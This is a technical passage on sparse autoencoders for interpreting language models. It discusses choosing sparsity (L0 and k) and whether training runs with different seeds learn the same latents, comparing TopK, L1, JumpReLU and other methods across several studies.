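In artificial data, the true L0 is the average number of features that the researchers switched on per input. A language model may have no equivalent number. *SoftSAE* (2026) argues that the number of relevant factors changes from one input to the next, so no fixed k is best for all of them. It trains an autoencoder to choose k for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) instead estimates the complexity of a text with a linear probe and gives more complex texts a larger k.

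This is a good objection to TopK, and Gao and colleagues raised it about their own method. It's much weaker against *Sparse but Wrong*, which is about the average L0. In that paper's artificial data, the number of active features also varies between inputs, and BatchTopK recovers the features when the average is right. The allocation in *AdaptiveK* doesn't show that complex texts contain more features either, because the method assigns more latents to them by design.

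A more serious objection is that features may not divide cleanly into active and inactive. In SynthSAEBench, an active feature usually has a strength of 4 or 5 and an inactive one has a strength of exactly zero. If a language model has many features at every strength down to almost zero, the number of active ones depends on the threshold chosen. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw a hint of this problem when they made feature strengths vary more widely. F1 fell for every kind of autoencoder because weak features became hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features.

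A reader of the post on L0 asked a related question about models with a nearly endless series of ever rarer features. The reply was that this concerns width more than L0, because even with infinitely many features, one can hope that only a small number are active on any given input. That hope is reasonable, but nobody has measured how many are active.

The best L0 still depends on the autoencoder's width. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that it fell from 11 to about 7.6 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 25 latents on the data with 50 features. That is the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even at this L0, the latents mixed in some of the features that had no latent of their own. Width seems to have the same effect in SynthSAEBench, where an L0 of 25 was a good setting for most of the narrow autoencoders, although 34 features are active on average.

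The k value of about 200 for Gemma therefore applies at most to autoencoders with around 32,768 latents on the tested layers. A wider autoencoder can represent more of the rare features, so it probably needs a larger k.

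## Whether repeated training finds the same latents

A number called the seed determines the random weights that training starts from. If two runs on the same data with different seeds learn different latents, any one latent may reflect the training run more than the language model. An explanation of that latent, or of how the model uses it, might no longer apply after retraining. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues add that, in practice, researchers would have to interpret the latents of every new autoencoder from scratch.

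### Matching latents from two runs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 7 in one run has no particular relation to latent 7 in another. Researchers therefore compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in the first run and every one in the second. They then pair the latents one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, usually with a method called the Hungarian algorithm. Suppose each run has three latents:

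| | Latent P, run 2 | Latent Q, run 2 | Latent R, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1, run 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Latent 2, run 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Latent 3, run 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Latent 2 is most similar to P, but pairing them would leave latent 3 with R, and their similarity is only 0.30. The best overall pairing is 1 with Q, 2 with R and 3 with P, with similarities of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55. Two of the three latents count as shared at the usual cut-off of 0.7, and all three do at 0.5.

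Some studies report the average similarity instead, which is 0.75 here. Others match each latent to its nearest neighbour, even if two latents share the same one. That raises the average to 0.77 in this example, and the difference is usually small in practice too.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, because among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.15. But two latents with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 45 degrees apart, so latents counted as "shared" can differ noticeably.

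### How many latents two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their initial weights differed. A latent counted as shared only if the encoder rows and the decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. 42% of latents met this test. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

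The similarities fell into two groups, close matches and nearly unrelated pairs. The second run therefore learned many of the same latents as the first and new ones in place of the rest, rather than slightly different versions of them all.

With seven more seeds, for nine runs in total, about 35% of the latents in an average run still had no match in any other run. The best-fitting curve for the decline levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many runs were added, though nine runs is a small number to extrapolate from.

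Agreement fell as the autoencoders got wider and as k increased, and rose with longer training. Very small autoencoders can learn highly repeatable latents. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3% across five seeds for an autoencoder with only 15 latents.

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU and Gated autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with the older L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK autoencoders did, even at the same sparsity.

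### The comparison at similar L0

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Their main experiment used 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, and they compared other kinds of autoencoder in the same setting. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a decoder direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more to its own, and unstable if at most 5% do.

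| Method | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

TopK and BatchTopK are almost equally repeatable, so sharing the budget across a batch has little effect on repeatability here. L1 is far more repeatable at a similar L0, and JumpReLU is in between.

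The L1 autoencoders also explain less variance, and Gerasimov and colleagues describe the pattern as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. That trade-off can't fully explain the difference in stability, because TopK with k = 32 explains about as much variance as L1 with an L0 of 91, yet 62% of the TopK latents are stable, compared with 76% of the L1 latents.

### Possible reasons for the difference

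Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in the conference version of their paper that the training loss has many local optima, and that TopK's discontinuous selection may make this worse. Hard selection could do this by amplifying small initial differences between latents. A latent that happens to rank among the top k at the start gets a gradient and improves, while a similar latent just below the cutoff gets none. With a different seed, a different latent gets this advantage. With a ReLU, every latent with a positive pre-activation gets a gradient, so the initial ranking should matter less.

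Neither study tested this hypothesis directly, and some of their results are evidence against it as the main cause. A larger k gives more latents a gradient, so early leads should matter less, but in both studies agreement between runs fell as k rose. JumpReLU also cuts latents off abruptly, yet it had fewer unstable latents than TopK.

Another possibility, also untested, is that the L1 penalty breaks ties between codes that reconstruct an input equally well. If k is larger than the input needs, TopK's loss is the same for all of these codes, and the one the autoencoder learns may depend on the seed. An L1 penalty is still lowest for the code with the smallest total activation. In the earlier example with the word "short", TopK with k = 2 has the same loss for separate latents as for an absorbed one, whereas the L1 penalty is lower for the absorbed latent. This would explain why a larger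 k reduces agreement. It would also mean that L1 runs sometimes converge on the worse solution.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested one mechanism that could explain which latents are unstable, but not why TopK has more of them. If many features lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, an autoencoder can describe that subspace with different sets of directions, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. They generated data in 32 dimensions with 80 features in general positions and 20 more in a single plane. TopK autoencoders found the 80 features in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

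The same pattern appears in GPT-2, where unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, and the subspace they span in one run is close to the one they span in another. Two runs can therefore find nearly the same subspace but divide it into different latents. This mechanism is enough to cause instability in the artificial data, but it may not account for every unstable latent in a language model.

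### Conditions for high agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues are more optimistic. *Position* argues that researchers can achieve high agreement and should report it routinely. The argument starts from a theorem in dictionary learning, which guarantees that two autoencoders learn the same directions, apart from order and scale, if three conditions hold:

- Both reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active latents per input.
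- No two different codes with at most k active latents give the same reconstruction. This is the spark condition, and it means that any 2k decoder directions must be linearly independent.
- The data covers enough combinations of active latents.

Real autoencoders don't meet the first condition, since they leave a substantial error. Meeting the third would take far too many examples. For M latents, the theorem's guarantee uses k × C(M, k)² examples, where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents. With 16,384 latents and k = 20, that is about 10¹³³. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. On artificial data with 16 features and k = 3, the formula gives about 940,000 examples, but TopK autoencoders trained on 50,000 already had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for standard L1 autoencoders.

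In that test, the width and k matched the data exactly. Agreement fell when the width did not match:

| Artificial data | Similarity to true features | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 160 latents for 80 features | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 latents for 800 features | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With too many latents, several can match one feature well, and runs differ in which ones they learn. No run can represent every feature if there are too few latents.

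Latents that fire more often also match more closely across training runs. In TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, matched pairs had an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. Closely matched latents also had similar explanations. When a language model rated how alike the two explanations in each pair were, on a scale from 1 to 10, the most similar group of pairs averaged 8.3 and the least similar averaged 1.7.

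*Position* suggests using agreement between runs to choose k, but runs can agree on the wrong latents. When k is too small, every run might blend features in the same way. The paper warns that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean that k is too low.

### p-annealing and a conflicting ranking

P-annealing has had at least one repeatability test, in the appendix of *Position*. The researchers trained seven kinds of autoencoder with three seeds on Pythia-160M and two on Gemma 2 2B, and measured the average similarity of matched decoder directions:

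| Method | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| p-annealing | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

P-annealing clearly beat the constant L1 penalty on Pythia but only tied with it on Gemma, and it was well behind TopK on both. These results compare each method at its most repeatable setting, so they don't show how p-annealing compares with the other methods at the same L0. On both models, p-annealing did best with the strongest penalty in the sweep, so a stronger one might have scored higher.

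The table also ranks TopK far above L1, whereas Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found the reverse. Besides the difference in L0, dead latents are a likely reason. A dead latent's direction is close to random, so it lowers the average similarity. If 40% of latents were dead with a similarity of 0.15 and the rest had a similarity of 0.80, the average would be 0.54. *Position* reports more dead or nearly dead latents in the L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders than in the TopK and Gated ones. Dead latents could also explain JumpReLU's low score on Pythia, since SAEBench's JumpReLU autoencoders had far more of them on Pythia than on Gemma. Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents.

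The two rankings may therefore measure different things. L1 seems to give more repeatable latents when few of them die, while TopK's latents are more repeatable under a training recipe that leaves many L1 latents dead. Nobody has yet checked this by recomputing the averages for live latents only.

### More data improves agreement slowly

In the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, loss recovered levelled off early, but the latents themselves took much longer to settle. For BatchTopK and ReLU, they used the strict test from Paulo and Belrose to compare autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. These are the shares of latents that matched the reference:

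| Training tokens | BatchTopK, Gemma 2 2B | ReLU, Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK, Qwen3-8B | ReLU, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% | 1.1% | 18.6% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% | 8.8% | 25.2% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% | 18.2% | 29.5% |

An autoencoder can preserve the model's predictions almost as well as the reference does, even when most of its latents point in noticeably different directions from the reference's.

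BatchTopK starts far behind ReLU in the share of latents that have a similar counterpart in another training run, but it catches up quickly. The initial gap depends on the similarity cut-off. On Qwen3-8B with 50 million tokens, BatchTopK is behind at a cut-off of 0.7 but ahead at 0.5, where 49.5% of its latents have a counterpart, compared with 41.4% for ReLU.

This experiment varies the amount of data rather than the seed, and the runs probably started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, both latents have the same index, which would almost never happen with independent starting weights. Sharing starting weights makes agreement easier and could also inflate ReLU's score, because latents that die early in both runs would match just by keeping those weights. L0 also differed between the two kinds of autoencoder. The comparison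 is therefore weaker evidence about sparsity rules than the one at similar L0.

Shared starting weights have misled researchers before. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection used the same seed, which probably helped another team match latents across layers.

More data alone may not make repeated runs find the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the latents of two runs converge as data grows, but only if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same latents. The second assumption fails if several sets of directions describe a subspace equally well. In the main TopK setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

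### Training changes that raise agreement

Aligned training, which fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction at 1, also makes latents more repeatable across runs. Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of TopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents and k = 20 on Gemma 2 2B, and measured the average similarity of each decoder direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run. Similarity was higher for aligned autoencoders than for ordinary ones throughout training, and the difference appeared early. Aligned training also improved repeatability in ReLU autoencoders.

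They attribute this to the constraint, which limits how far the encoder can diverge from the decoder. Part of the gain may come from having almost no dead latents, since their measure averages over all latents. When they combined the constraint with p-annealing, they measured reconstruction and dead latents but not repeatability.

Penalizing the size of the weights can also make latents much more repeatable across training runs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added such a penalty to TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that passed a strict matching test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left most latents dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 alive in one autoencoder with k = 40. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the improvement comes from having fewer live latents,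 since narrower autoencoders are more repeatable anyway.

### Different samples from a larger set

Unmatched latents may still be useful. If a language model has far more features than an autoencoder has latents, each run might find a different valid subset. Paulo and Belrose found some support for this, since many unmatched latents had good explanations, although matched ones were easier to explain on average. One unmatched latent detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that explanation could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated the latent. The closest latent in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the model's features.

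On this view, it makes sense to combine runs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) did this in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* and got better reconstruction than with a single autoencoder that had the same total number of latents. The combined autoencoders were also better at detecting concepts and removing spurious correlations. The reconstruction result is weak evidence that the extra latents are real features, because averaging several imperfect reconstructions tends to lower the error whatever the latents represent.

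Gerasimov and colleagues give reasons to value unstable latents less than stable ones. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their explanations more often described word fragments or punctuation. Removing unstable latents also did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency.

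Checking repeatability also reveals a failure that automated interpretability misses. Many latents for an untrained GPT-2 had high explanation scores, as in SAEBench's test with random weights, but very few were stable across seeds. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting repeatability alongside reconstruction loss.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept only the 16,384 most repeatable ones to build a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK autoencoder and remained competitive on SAEBench. This method avoids most of the trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but it requires training several autoencoders to get one.
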